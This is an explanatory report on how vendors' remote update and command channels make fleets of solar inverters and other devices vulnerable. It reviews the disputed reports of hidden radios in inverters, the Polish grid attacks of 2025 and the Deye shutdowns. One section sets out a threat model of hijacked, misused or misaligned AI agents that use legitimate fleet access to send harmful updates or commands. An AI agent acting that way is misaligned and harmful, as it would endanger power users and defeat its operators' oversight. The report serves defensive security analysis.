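# Remotely updatable physical devices as an attack surface for compromised AI agents

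## How can one software update reach a whole fleet of physical devices?

Solar inverters, home batteries, drones, industrial robots and cars now receive much of their software, and many of their instructions, over a network, usually from servers run by the manufacturer. One engineering team can therefore maintain hundreds of thousands of machines without visiting any of them, but one mistake, or one intruder with the right access, can alter them all at once. A system's attack surface is the set of points where somebody could interfere with it. For remotely updatable machines, much of the attack surface is in the vendor's servers, staff accounts and cryptographic keys. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as code, accounts and networks, can also hold such accounts, and an agent that goes wrong has all the access those accounts provide.

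### The devices

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current used by homes and the electricity grid. The world has almost 3 terawatts of solar capacity, which supplies nearly 9% of its electricity, and none of it could function without inverters, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026).

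*Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters* (McCarthy, Marron and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a modern home inverter also sends the panels' power to the household, the grid or a battery, and draws on the battery when the house or the grid runs short. To do this, it measures grid conditions and exchanges data with the utility or another company. Its firmware, the software stored in the device that runs its hardware, controls all of this, as well as the safety functions that cut the power flow when conditions become dangerous.

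Inverters, along with batteries, vehicle chargers and other small grid-connected assets, are known as distributed energy resources (DERs). *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), a study of solar equipment on the public internet, also includes in this group the meters and gateways that monitor and control them. A large power station has an operator with trained staff and legal duties, while a rooftop system is often the responsibility of a homeowner.

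*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, describes who can access solar power systems remotely. A typical rooftop inverter connects to the manufacturer's cloud service through the household router or a SIM card. The owner monitors it through an app, the installer changes its settings through a portal, and outside energy services connect through an interface that the manufacturer wrote, so the manufacturer decides how much access everyone else gets. Manufacturers themselves typically need the highest level of access, which covers firmware, settings and direct control. At large solar farms, the manufacturer usually loses direct access once the plant is running but still supplies the firmware.

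A fleet is all the devices that one vendor or operator can reach through the same management system. SolarPower Europe counts more than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, that each control well over 3 gigawatts of installed inverters. Other companies also have fleets. *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar & Storage Industry*, from the US solar trade association SEIA, points to virtual power plants, in which a company runs a large group of distributed energy resources (DERs) through one central platform as if they were a single power station.

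Vendors of robots and vehicles often keep new software on their own servers, in many cases alongside tools for managing the fleet or helping a stuck machine. Small drones can receive more than software over such a link. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) distinguishes over-the-air updates, which deliver executable material such as firmware and security patches over a network, from "data loads" such as maps, settings and missions. Tampering with a mission file can send a drone to the wrong place even if its firmware is sound.

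### Why vendors update devices remotely

Even well-made software contains flaws that emerge after the device is installed. McCarthy and colleagues advise owners to install security updates as soon as possible, and to replace a device soon after its maker stops issuing them. This is harder for inverters than for laptops because inverters stay in service for many years, often on roofs or in remote fields, and sending a technician to each one would cost more than many repairs are worth. In *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, a reference design from the body that develops internet standards, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) regard updates without human intervention as the key to fixing flaws at scale.

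Devices that don't receive updates are also dangerous. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and CISA's Australian counterpart, warns that publishing a patch can even raise the risk for those who don't install it, because attackers study patches to find flaws in the old version. SolarPower Europe observed that low-cost inverter makers seldom issue updates at all, and that installers feel little pressure to apply them. Disconnecting devices from their vendors would therefore close one route for attackers but leave known flaws exploitable. Updates by USB stick would still be possible, and some older inverters rely on them, but somebody has to take the stick to every house, and it can carry malicious software.

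### The path of an update

Developers write an update as source code, compile it into a firmware image (the file that will replace the device's current software) and test it. CISA recommends testing in conditions close to the customer's, then having the company's own staff use the new version before anyone outside does. This is easy with a phone app but harder with an inverter, because the company has to keep real hardware of every supported model in a laboratory.

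The finished image then goes through code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature so that a device can check who approved its software. The signer uses a private key, which must stay secret, to compute a signature that is valid only for that exact image. Each device stores the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. *An Efficiency Firmware Verification Framework for Public Key Infrastructure with Smart Grid* (2025) describes a simple process for equipment such as smart meters, in which a developer uploads the file to a signing website, an administrator reviews and approves it, and the file is signed with the administrator's key. Stricter arrangements require two or more people to approve each signature.

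In the design of Moran and colleagues, the image is next published on a firmware server with a manifest, a short signed file that identifies the author, the device models that the firmware fits and the place to download it. A separate program, the status tracker, records which version each device runs and notifies devices when a new one is ready. Some devices check for updates at intervals, and others wait for a notice from the server.

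The design separates writing firmware from releasing it. The author of the firmware does not have permission to place it on the server and start an update alone, and must hand it to the device operator, who decides whether and when to release it. When a manufacturer both writes the firmware and runs the fleet, the two jobs stay separate only if its internal rules require it.

On arrival, the device works through a series of checks:

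- whether it holds the public key that matches the signature, and whether the owner of that key has permission to make this change;
- whether the image has changed since somebody signed it;
- whether the update fits this model of device;
- whether the update is newer than the firmware already running.

If every check passes, the device stores the image and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first after any restart, checks the signature again before starting the new firmware, in case someone altered the image in storage. The device then reports its new version to the vendor.

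Updates sometimes fail, and a device in a hard-to-reach place can't wait for a technician to repair it. Many devices therefore keep the previous image as a backup and return to it if the new one won't start. This rollback is in tension with the rule that devices should accept only newer versions. An old image still has a valid signature but may contain a flaw the vendor has since fixed, so an attacker could bring the flaw back if the device accepted any old signed image. Moran and colleagues have the device compare sequence numbers and refuse the older image. A vendor can still withdraw a bad release across its fleet by publishing the earlier code again under a higher number.

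The systems and accounts that carry out all these steps, from the developer's computer to the firmware server, form the update channel.

### What a valid signature proves

*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) says that a valid signature shows only who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has changed it since. Signing therefore stops an attacker who intercepts the download, or one who breaks into the firmware server but cannot get the signing key.

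A valid signature does not show that the code is safe. A signing system will sign code that contains a programming error, and it will sign malicious code if somebody inserts it before the signing step or persuades the approver to accept it. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code as a threat, along with theft of the private key and misplaced trust in a key. In each case, every device in the fleet would run its checks correctly and install the harmful version.

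Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". Remote code execution means running a program of one's choice on somebody else's computer. It is among the most serious things an intruder can achieve, and an update system provides it by design to whoever holds the authority to issue updates. Moran and colleagues' architecture allows a device in critical infrastructure to require a second signature from its operator, which is one of several stricter signing schemes that reduce the dependence on a single key.

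### Commands, hidden radios and exposed devices

Many changes to a device, such as switching it off or limiting its output, need only an instruction, not new software. The systems and accounts used to send these instructions to a fleet are called the command channel. Code signing does not protect this channel, because no new code arrives. The device follows the instruction because it came from the right server, and the server sent it because somebody logged in with the right account.

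The best-known large update of this kind was benign. In 2015, the manufacturer Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric reprogrammed about 800,000 microinverters on Oahu in a single day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*. A microinverter serves a single solar panel, and these averaged about 175 watts each. Together they could deliver up to 140 megawatts, nearly as much as the state's largest conventional power plant, and they made up roughly 60% of the island's distributed solar capacity. Older standards had required solar systems to shut down at the first irregularity in voltage or frequency, which could turn a minor disturbance on a small grid into a larger one. The new settings kept the systems running through such irregularities. Enphase's servers already communicated with every microinverter every five minutes, so the company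 only had to send new parameters. Enphase estimated the savings at tens of millions of dollars.

The Oahu change also shows that the two channels can overlap. A setting that stays in force for years can act much like new firmware, and Moran and colleagues' manifest system can deliver configuration data as well as code. SolarPower Europe distinguishes the channels by timing, separating "direct controls" from "delayed control" through firmware and software updates. For a defender, the practical difference is which safeguards apply, since a vendor may guard its signing key carefully and still let hundreds of installers change settings with a password.

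Two other routes avoid the vendor's servers. The first is an undocumented component, meaning a part missing from the product's documentation for whatever reason. An undocumented radio could in principle give someone a connection that bypasses the owner's firewall, though press reports of such radios in solar inverters remain disputed. The second is a device that can be reached directly from the public internet. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* considers an attacker who finds a device's control page open, with a weak password or none, and could then change its power settings, restart it or in some cases load firmware. The security company Forescout found around 35,000 solar devices exposed in this way worldwide, 76% of them in Europe, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*.

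| Route | What travels over it | Where access is decided | What code signing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update channel | New firmware or software | Build, signing and delivery systems | Stops code that nobody approved; lets through harmful code with a valid signature |
| Command channel | Instructions and settings | Fleet-management servers and accounts | Nothing, since no new code arrives |
| Undocumented radio | Depends on the part and its wiring | Whoever can contact the part | Depends on what the part can alter |
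| Exposed device | Settings, sometimes firmware | The device's own login, if it has one | Helps only against unsigned firmware |

An exposed device gives an attacker access only to that device, while an update or command channel gives access to a whole fleet. Some exposed systems can also provide a command channel. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* includes installers' portals and fleet platforms among the systems an attacker might find on the public internet, and a badly protected platform lets the attacker send commands to every device it manages.

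### Why many devices fail together

A hypothetical example helps to show the effect of sharing. A vendor has sold 200,000 inverters of 5 kilowatts each, or 1 gigawatt in total.

If hardware faults independently stop one inverter in a thousand each day in a 1-gigawatt fleet of 200,000 inverters, about 200 fail daily. The resulting loss of about 1 megawatt varies little from day to day. If instead a flaw in the shared firmware has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of stopping every inverter, the long-run average loss is still 1 megawatt, but there are long periods with no loss and occasional days when the whole gigawatt is lost.

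McCarthy and colleagues make the same argument without calculations. They say that compromising one home inverter would have a minimal effect on today's grid, but an attack on many may have a significant effect as utilities come to depend on solar power. They also say that vendors sometimes share software across product lines, so a weakness in a household model may also expose the larger commercial models. Inverters owned separately by two hundred thousand households can still all depend on the same code.

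Accounts can link devices in the same way. DNV found in its site assessments that default usernames and passwords are very common in solar plants of every size. It also found access controls missing so often that the SolarPower Europe study assumes anyone with remote access has full access, including the ability to start and stop the inverter and change its software. The assumption is deliberately cautious, and the study acknowledges that many brands restrict what each party can do. Where a brand does not, an installer's shared login gives full access to the inverters of all that installer's customers.

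The usual defence against a bad update is to release it in stages. The imaginary vendor might first send its new firmware to 1% of the fleet (2,000 devices, or 10 megawatts) and wait. If those inverters misbehave, the vendor halts the release with at most 10 megawatts affected. The actual figure would usually be lower, since panels rarely run at full power and produce nothing at night. If all goes well, a second stage would bring the total to 10% of the fleet (20,000 devices, or 100 megawatts) before the rest follow. CISA recommends staged releases for configuration changes as well as code, with an emergency stop and a tested way to restore the last good version. Its guide mainly covers phones, laptops and cloud services, and notes that other fields may need a different balance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) introduced the same guide by citing the CrowdStrike outage that year,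 in which a faulty update from a security company disrupted computers around the world.

Staging catches only faults that appear during the wait, and only if somebody is watching the first 2,000 inverters. When attackers are already using a flaw, each day of waiting leaves the other 198,000 unprotected. Staging also gives no protection if the account that starts a release can skip the stages. And it applies only to updates, so an instruction to switch off could still go to all 200,000 inverters at once unless the vendor has put a similar limit on commands.

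An update can't reach devices that are offline. SolarPower Europe assumes that 70% of small solar installations have an internet connection and believes the true share is above 90%, partly because some manufacturers limit the warranty on equipment that stays offline. At 70%, the imaginary vendor could reach 140,000 of its 200,000 inverters. The other 60,000 would receive neither bad updates nor fixes.

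### Three kinds of compromised agent

Everything so far applies to human engineers and intruders, and to honest mistakes. AI agents become relevant when a company lets them write firmware, approve releases or run a fleet platform, or when an outsider uses one to break in. SEIA expects the attack surface to grow as energy companies use AI to optimise their equipment. It says a compromised AI deployment could cause anything from lost efficiency to the failure of grid components, but cites no case of this happening.

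An agent can be compromised in three ways:

- A hijacked agent follows the instructions of an outsider who has gained influence over it.
- A misused agent does what its operator asks, and the operator intends harm.
- A misaligned agent pursues an aim that its operator did not give it.

The inverter receiving the update cannot detect whether the agent that sent it was hijacked, misused or misaligned. It checks a signature or a login, and both would be valid if the agent had legitimate access. The three cases pose different problems for defenders. If the agent was hijacked, there is an outsider to find and shut out, and the operator will want to help. If it was misused, the operator is the adversary, so safeguards that rely on the operator's honesty fail. If it was misaligned, there may be no human adversary, and a search for stolen passwords or a break-in would turn up nothing.

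## Have hidden communication modules been found in solar inverters?

US inspectors have found a few Chinese-made solar inverters whose communication features did not match their documentation. No published evidence shows that anyone added those features to cause harm. Public information comes mainly from a May 2025 Reuters story that relied on two anonymous sources, and from press accounts of an unreleased US government analysis from January 2026.

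### The Reuters report

On 14 May 2025, Reuters reported that US energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made inverters, in a story that the South African site TechCentral reprinted. Two people familiar with the matter said that US experts who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the two said that such devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up over the previous nine months in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Later accounts emphasized the cellular radios, but that detail came from one person and concerned batteries. Reuters did not specify what kind of device the experts had found in the inverters.

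Both people asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to speak to the press. They would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell how common the devices are. Five affected units out of ten would suggest a common practice, while five out of ten thousand might mean only that a few units were packed with the wrong manual.

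Utilities that use Chinese inverters typically install firewalls to block direct communication with China, but a cellular radio connects through a mobile network, so its traffic never passes through the owner's firewall. One of the two people said this amounted to "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". That claim is about what someone might do with such a device. Reuters described no test in which one of the devices switched off an inverter or changed its settings.

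Nobody Reuters quoted by name said they had seen a device. Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, spoke about China's interest in being able to disrupt other countries' infrastructure. Uri Sadot of SolarEdge, an Israeli inverter manufacturer, spoke about what someone who controlled many home inverters could do. A spokesman for the US Department of Energy said there were significant challenges with how manufacturers disclose and document functions, and that the functionality "may not have malicious intent". The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of smearing China's infrastructure achievements.

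Two days later, in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. Outsiders could not check what the anonymous sources said, and manufacturers could not answer a charge that named none of them. The sources could still be right, and people who inspect grid equipment for a government may have good reason to stay anonymous.

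### The Department of Energy's inspection

The Department of Energy responded to the press reports with its own analysis, dated 20 January 2026, which it shared with some companies in the energy industry but did not publish. Two news organisations obtained it. Nichola Groom described it for Reuters on 10 February 2026, and the trade journal pv magazine covered it in *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*.

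The two accounts agree on the main results. The department's national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. In two of them, inspectors observed communications that differed from the official documentation, and the department judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional". Groom quotes the department's overall conclusion that there was "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined".

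That sentence is narrower than the headlines it produced. "No definitive evidence" leaves room for suspicious signs that fell short of proof. "Wireless" excludes anything harmful that works over an ordinary network cable, and "examined" limits the finding to about 30 machines. Groom's opening sentence, that officials found "no evidence" of malicious equipment, omits "definitive".

The analysis only partly contradicts the 2025 story. The anonymous sources said that some inverters contained communication devices missing from their documentation, and the laboratories did find two inverters that didn't match theirs. The department rejected the sinister interpretation of such mismatches. Neither press account gives the makes or models of the inverters tested, or says whether they included any of the machines behind the first story. The accounts also don't describe the two mismatches, which could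 have been anything from an extra radio to a Bluetooth function left out of the manual. Neither mentions an inspection of batteries, so the department's result does not settle the claim about cellular radios.

Within about six months, the government had restricted imports of foreign-made inverters on security grounds. A malicious device would have strengthened its case, which makes it less likely that the government played down an embarrassing discovery. It might still have kept a discovery secret to protect intelligence methods. Publishing the analysis, with the list of models and test methods, would let outside engineers judge for themselves.

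The department warned that any device able to communicate carries a risk of remote access, and that complicated supply chains create opportunities to insert malicious components. It advised buyers to learn the full capabilities of the products they buy, check which communication protocols are active on their devices and disable those they don't need.

### How an innocent radio goes undocumented

According to pv magazine, the department noted that "as built" documentation often reflects only the communication features that are activated. For example, a manufacturer might sell an inverter in three versions, with a cellular connection, with Wi-Fi or with a network cable only. Because designing and certifying three circuit boards is expensive, it makes one board with all the parts and uses firmware to disable the features each customer has not bought. The manual for the cable version mentions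 only the cable, so an inspector who opens that version would find two undocumented radios even though the manufacturer had not tried to hide them.

A radio may also be there only because it is built into another part. Many inexpensive chips combine a processor with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and a designer may choose one for its processor alone. A reader commenting on Schneier's post similarly said that using a common chip across products cuts inventory and development costs. Contracts are another source of confusion. The department observed that manufacturers may keep access to a device for warranty or safety purposes, and that contracts often cover this only with the phrase "as required". A buyer could therefore have agreed to remote access without knowing which part provides it.

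An undocumented component is malicious only if somebody included it in order to do harm. Comparing a circuit board with a manual is enough to show that a part is undocumented, but showing malice requires evidence about purpose. Some physical evidence would help:

- whether the radio has power and an antenna;
- in the case of a cellular radio, whether it has a SIM and an active subscription, which would leave records with the mobile network;
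- whether the firmware contains code to operate it, and what that code does;
- whether it has any path to the circuits that control power.

A radio with no antenna and no code to run it is probably a leftover part. A working modem with a paid subscription, code that hides its traffic and a connection to the power controls would be very hard to explain innocently. Neither the 2025 Reuters story nor the accounts of the department's analysis include such details about the modules.

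A radio installed without malicious intent can still be a security problem. If firmware turned it off, new firmware may be able to turn it on, which would let whoever controls the update channel open a hidden connection. An owner who does not know about the radio will not monitor it or ask the manufacturer to remove it, so buyers have reason to demand complete documentation even from manufacturers they trust. In 2025 the department said it was working on the gaps through contract terms and software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. Such a list would reveal a radio only through the code that operates it, so buyers would also need a list of hardware parts.

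### What thirty inverters can show

Suppose that the laboratories had picked 30 inverters at random from all the Chinese-made inverters on the US grid, and would have recognised a malicious one on sight. If a share *p* of all those inverters were malicious, each pick would have a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the probability of 30 clean picks in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

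(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty clean inverters would therefore be good evidence that no more than about 9.5% of the total are malicious, but much weaker evidence against a small malicious share.

| True share of malicious inverters | Chance that 30 random picks include none |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 9.5% | 5% |

If one inverter in a hundred were malicious, the laboratories would have had about a three-in-four chance of finding none in a sample of 30. Lowering the upper bound on the malicious share to 1% would take 299 clean inverters. The two mismatches among the 30 inverters give a rate of 6.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 22%, so incomplete documentation could be rare or fairly common.

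The real sample was probably not random, and it is unclear which way that skews the calculation. The department began its work because of press reports, so it may have chosen models that already looked suspicious. In that case, a clean result is more reassuring than the calculation suggests. It may instead have taken whatever was easy to obtain. If a supplier had altered only certain shipments, a laboratory buying from an ordinary distributor would have had little chance of receiving an altered inverter.

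Inverters of the same model also share a design, so they are not independent. If the 30 inverters came from ten models, and any malicious part belonged to the design, the laboratories in effect tested only ten designs. The upper bound on the share of malicious models would then be about 26%. But a single inverter would be enough to check a whole model, and a few manufacturers dominate the market. Huawei alone accounted for 29% of the world's inverter shipments in 2022, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited by Reuters, although it had left the US market in 2019. A well-chosen set of 30 inverters might cover most of the Chinese models on a country's grid. Outsiders can't tell how close the department came to that without the list of models.

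The calculation's weakest assumption is that a malicious inverter looks malicious. Taking a device apart reveals its chips, but what those chips do depends on the firmware. A harmful function could sit unused until an instruction arrives, and an inspector who watched the device's traffic for a week would see nothing odd. Finding the function requires extracting and analysing the firmware, which is slow. The department's recommendations to industry include detailed firmware analysis, but the results apply only to the version examined, and the manufacturer's next update could add a harmful function.

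A manufacturer that wanted to misuse its inverters would also have little need for a hidden radio in most homes. The SolarPower Europe study found that manufacturers typically already have the highest level of access through the declared connection to their cloud service. A secret cellular link would help mainly at sites where a utility has blocked that connection.

### The Danish circuit boards

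On 21 May 2025, one week after the first Reuters story, the trade association Green Power Denmark said that a routine examination had found unexplained electronic components on imported circuit boards. The boards were due to go into equipment for the country's energy supply but had not yet been installed. Jørgen Christensen, the association's technical director, told Reuters that the supplier might have had no malicious intent, and that the boards might have been designed for several purposes, which would explain the extra parts. He added that the parts should not be there in any case. He would not name the country of origin, describe what the components could do or say whether the boards were meant for solar equipment.

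In late May, after the Danish find, SolarPower Europe urged the European Union to adopt strict cybersecurity rules for solar infrastructure. In early June, Green Power Denmark told pv magazine that the components were unrelated to solar inverters and to the reports from the United States. It said they belonged to other energy supply technology, which it did not specify while the investigation continued.

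The connection had already come up in the Danish parliament. Folketinget's *Samrådsspørgsmål Æ* (2025), a question to the energy minister dated 4 June, asked whether controls on imported electronics protected Danish energy infrastructure against hidden threats. It cited a newspaper article whose headline recalled a "disturbing American find". In his answer on 2 October (Folketinget, 2025), the minister reported no result from the investigation. He said that a law Denmark had tightened that year made each company responsible for assessing the components it buys, and that nobody could guarantee full security. He also cited the Danish military intelligence service, which considered China capable of destructive cyberattacks but thought it unlikely that China currently intended any against Danish targets.

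The Danish case is evidence that routine checks can catch undocumented parts before installation, and that buyers sometimes receive boards they can't fully explain. It is not a second report of hidden radios in inverters.

### The modems on port cranes

A similar dispute had arisen over port cranes a year earlier. Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned company, makes over 70% of the world's shipping cranes, according to Fortune (2024). More than 200 Chinese-made cranes stand in US ports, nearly 80% of the total by the US Coast Guard's count, and operators can often control them remotely. In March 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a congressional investigation had found over a dozen remotely accessible cellular modems on cranes.

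ZPMC replied on 10 March that its cranes "do not pose a cybersecurity risk to any port" and that the reports could mislead the public "without sufficient factual review", as quoted by Lin (2024) in *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company*. The quoted statements do not deny that the cranes carry modems. A modem that technicians use for maintenance would be consistent with both the congressional finding and the company's reply.

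The crane case is easier to assess than the inverter story because it has a named maker, a rough count and a public response, though the purpose of the modems is still in dispute. Reuters' *Shanghai Zhenhua Denies Posing Cybersecurity Risk To US Ports* (2024) reports that the congressional committees were already examining ZPMC's installation of equipment from the Swiss engineering group ABB on cranes bound for the United States, and had invited ABB's executives to explain the relationship at public hearings. Responsibility for a part can be hard to trace, because an unexpected modem could have come from the company that built the machine, the company that supplied its electronics, or a later contractor.

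### How later documents used the first report

The 2025 inverter story drew policy demands within hours. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) reported the first reactions. The head of SEIA called the matter serious and "even more reason" for Congress to keep the tax credits that support domestic manufacturing. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents some European solar companies, called for audits and a fully transparent software bill of materials. Earlier that month, it had asked for limits on remote access by "high risk" Chinese manufacturers. Both groups may have been right about security, but their members stood to gain from the policies they proposed.

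In a November letter published by Rep. Fulcher's office (2025), more than 50 members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary to restrict imports of Chinese inverters for critical infrastructure. They wrote that a Reuters investigation had "revealed" undisclosed communication devices in Chinese equipment "deployed across the nation", although Reuters had attributed the claim to two anonymous people and had not reported how many devices there were or where. The members could not have mentioned the Department of Energy's analysis, which came two months later.

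American Security Project's *China's Unseen Cyber Threat to Energy Security* states as fact that US experts found "secret radios" in some Chinese inverters and battery systems, and that these components create "hidden backdoors". A backdoor is a deliberate way around a system's security, so the term assumes an intent that nobody has publicly demonstrated. The paper also places the radios in inverters as well as batteries, although Reuters's source had described them in batteries.

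The Reuters story remained influential after the Department of Energy's analysis appeared. In 2026 the German broadcaster DW cited the reported discovery as a reason for growing European concern, while noting that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters*, from July 2026, said that later reports had refuted the finding but that the perception of Chinese inverters as a security risk had "solidified". "Refuted" is too strong, because the department confirmed that some inverters do not match their documentation and its analysis did not cover every claim in the original story.

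When the US communications regulator restricted foreign-made inverters later that month, PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* pointed out that the department had found no evidence of malicious equipment months earlier. The regulator's notice, FCC (2026), mentions neither the Reuters story nor the department's analysis, and bases the restriction on the remote connections that inverters have by design. In August, a further notice from the FCC (2026) revised the definition to cover wired as well as wireless connections, so it applies to a foreign-made grid inverter whether it has a documented Ethernet port or a hidden radio.

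## Has anyone disabled grid devices remotely on a large scale?

In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms in a single day, but the farms kept generating electricity. A year earlier, during a dispute over sales rights, an inverter manufacturer's own software shut down an unknown number of home systems. No outsider is known to have taken over an inverter manufacturer's update or command channel and used it to cut power to the public.

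### The attacks on Polish wind and solar farms

The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. It covers coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers struck during snowy, cold weather. They aimed to destroy equipment and data, and did not demand a ransom.

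A wind or solar farm feeds the public grid through a substation, which usually has no staff on site. Inside, a controller called a remote terminal unit reports the farm's condition to the local distribution company and passes the company's instructions back. The attackers disabled these controllers and other substation equipment, including, in two cases, the relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. CERT Polska describes no damage to turbines, panels or inverters. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating because they don't need constant instructions.

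At all the farms, anyone on the internet could reach the remote-access equipment, which required only a password. Many of the devices behind it still had their factory passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto the controllers, which then kept restarting instead of running normally. At the others, they deleted the controllers' files. They also reset communications equipment and changed its settings, probably to delay repairs.

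Code signing could have made the firmware attack harder. Newer versions of the controllers' software can check a signature before accepting firmware, but the owner has to turn the check on, and none of the farms with suitable controllers had done so. Even with the check on, a flaw allowed an attacker to get around it until the manufacturer fixed the flaw in a later release.

The attackers broke into the farms' own networks, without needing any vendor's fleet system, and reached a large scale by repeating the attack across sites. CERT Polska notes that energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login can give access to several. It also found signs that the attackers had automated part of the destruction. Dragos, an industrial security company that took part in the response, points out in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*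 that standardised configurations also make attacks easier to repeat. It calls this the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources at scale.

Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on grid stability. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish system at that time. It does not explain why the attackers did not disrupt generation. Dragos thinks attackers with this kind of access could do more if they learned more about individual sites or reached more of them at once.

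At the large heat and power plant, suspicious network activity dated back to March 2025. On 29 December the attackers tried to erase the data on the plant's computers with a program called a wiper. Security software halted it on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and a modified version also failed later that day. A different wiper, probably written mostly by a language model, hit the manufacturing company.

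Officials have disagreed about how close Poland came to losing power. According to Dragos, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* quotes a senior minister who said the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, from July 2026, claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for the large plant's heat customers. Its analysis of the wind and solar farms does not support the idea that losing them alone would have caused a blackout.

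### The second heat and power plant

On 8 August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had hit another heat and power plant on the day of the December incident. The plant supplies heat to 50,000 residents. At this plant they stopped machinery by halting several industrial controllers and locking them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water, and the combined production of heat and electricity stopped.

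The plant's operators began recovery about half an hour after the disruption started, while the attackers were still in the network, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded backups of the control programs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. CERT Polska calls the outage short but does not say how long it lasted.

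The attackers had reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. The network was configured to let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that took this route, but it surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that this configuration is common in Poland. Even a wind farm that produces little power can therefore be valuable to an attacker because of what it connects to.

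At first, the plant's staff did not suspect an attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the others. Confirming this took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had deleted their logs. If this plant had been the only target, the stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's error. Other attacks may have been mistaken for accidents, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

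### Which Russian service was responsible?

The published assessments all point to Russia, but they disagree about which of its intelligence services carried out the attacks. ESET, the security company whose software blocked the wiper at a Polish energy company, attributes it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that researchers commonly link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. ESET found that the wiper worked much like one used in Ukraine in November 2025, which it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence, and that the attackers spread it through the network in a similar way. As evidence against the attribution, ESET notes that Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland were usually covert or disguised as ransomware. Dragos, with moderate confidence, blames a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

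To identify the attackers, CERT Polska relied mainly on the servers and routers they had used. These largely matched the infrastructure of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which has links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). No one had publicly attributed a destructive attack to this group before. CERT Polska also saw similarities between the wiper and Sandworm's tools, but judged them too general to be conclusive and could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

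Both findings could be correct. ESET's attribution covers only the wiper, since ESET could not see how the attackers first got in. ESET suggests that another group may have broken in first, as it had confirmed happening in Ukraine in 2025, when one group broke into organisations and handed the access to Sandworm. CERT Polska, however, concluded that a single actor was behind all the attacks described in its January report.

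On 13 July 2026 the UK government and the European Union blamed the Polish attacks on Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm. Poland welcomed the EU's statement the same day. The announcements give no technical evidence about the attacks, although the governments may have intelligence they cannot publish. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks, and The Record reports that President Vladimir Putin had called European accusations baseless the month before. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attacks, lists both attributions. The case against the FSB is now the stronger of the two, because both the infrastructure evidence and the official statements support it.

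### The Deye inverters that stopped working

In November 2024, some owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found their systems not working and a message on the screen telling them to contact a dealer. EG4 Electronics (2024), a US supplier of rival inverters, said that homeowners' inverters had been disabled without authorisation and that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements.

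Deye also makes inverters for the American brand Sol-Ark. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the personal IT blog BornCity, says Sol-Ark had held exclusive US sales rights since 2018, but other companies had been selling Deye-branded units there. The blog first reported that Sol-Ark's own inverters were affected, then corrected this to say they were not.

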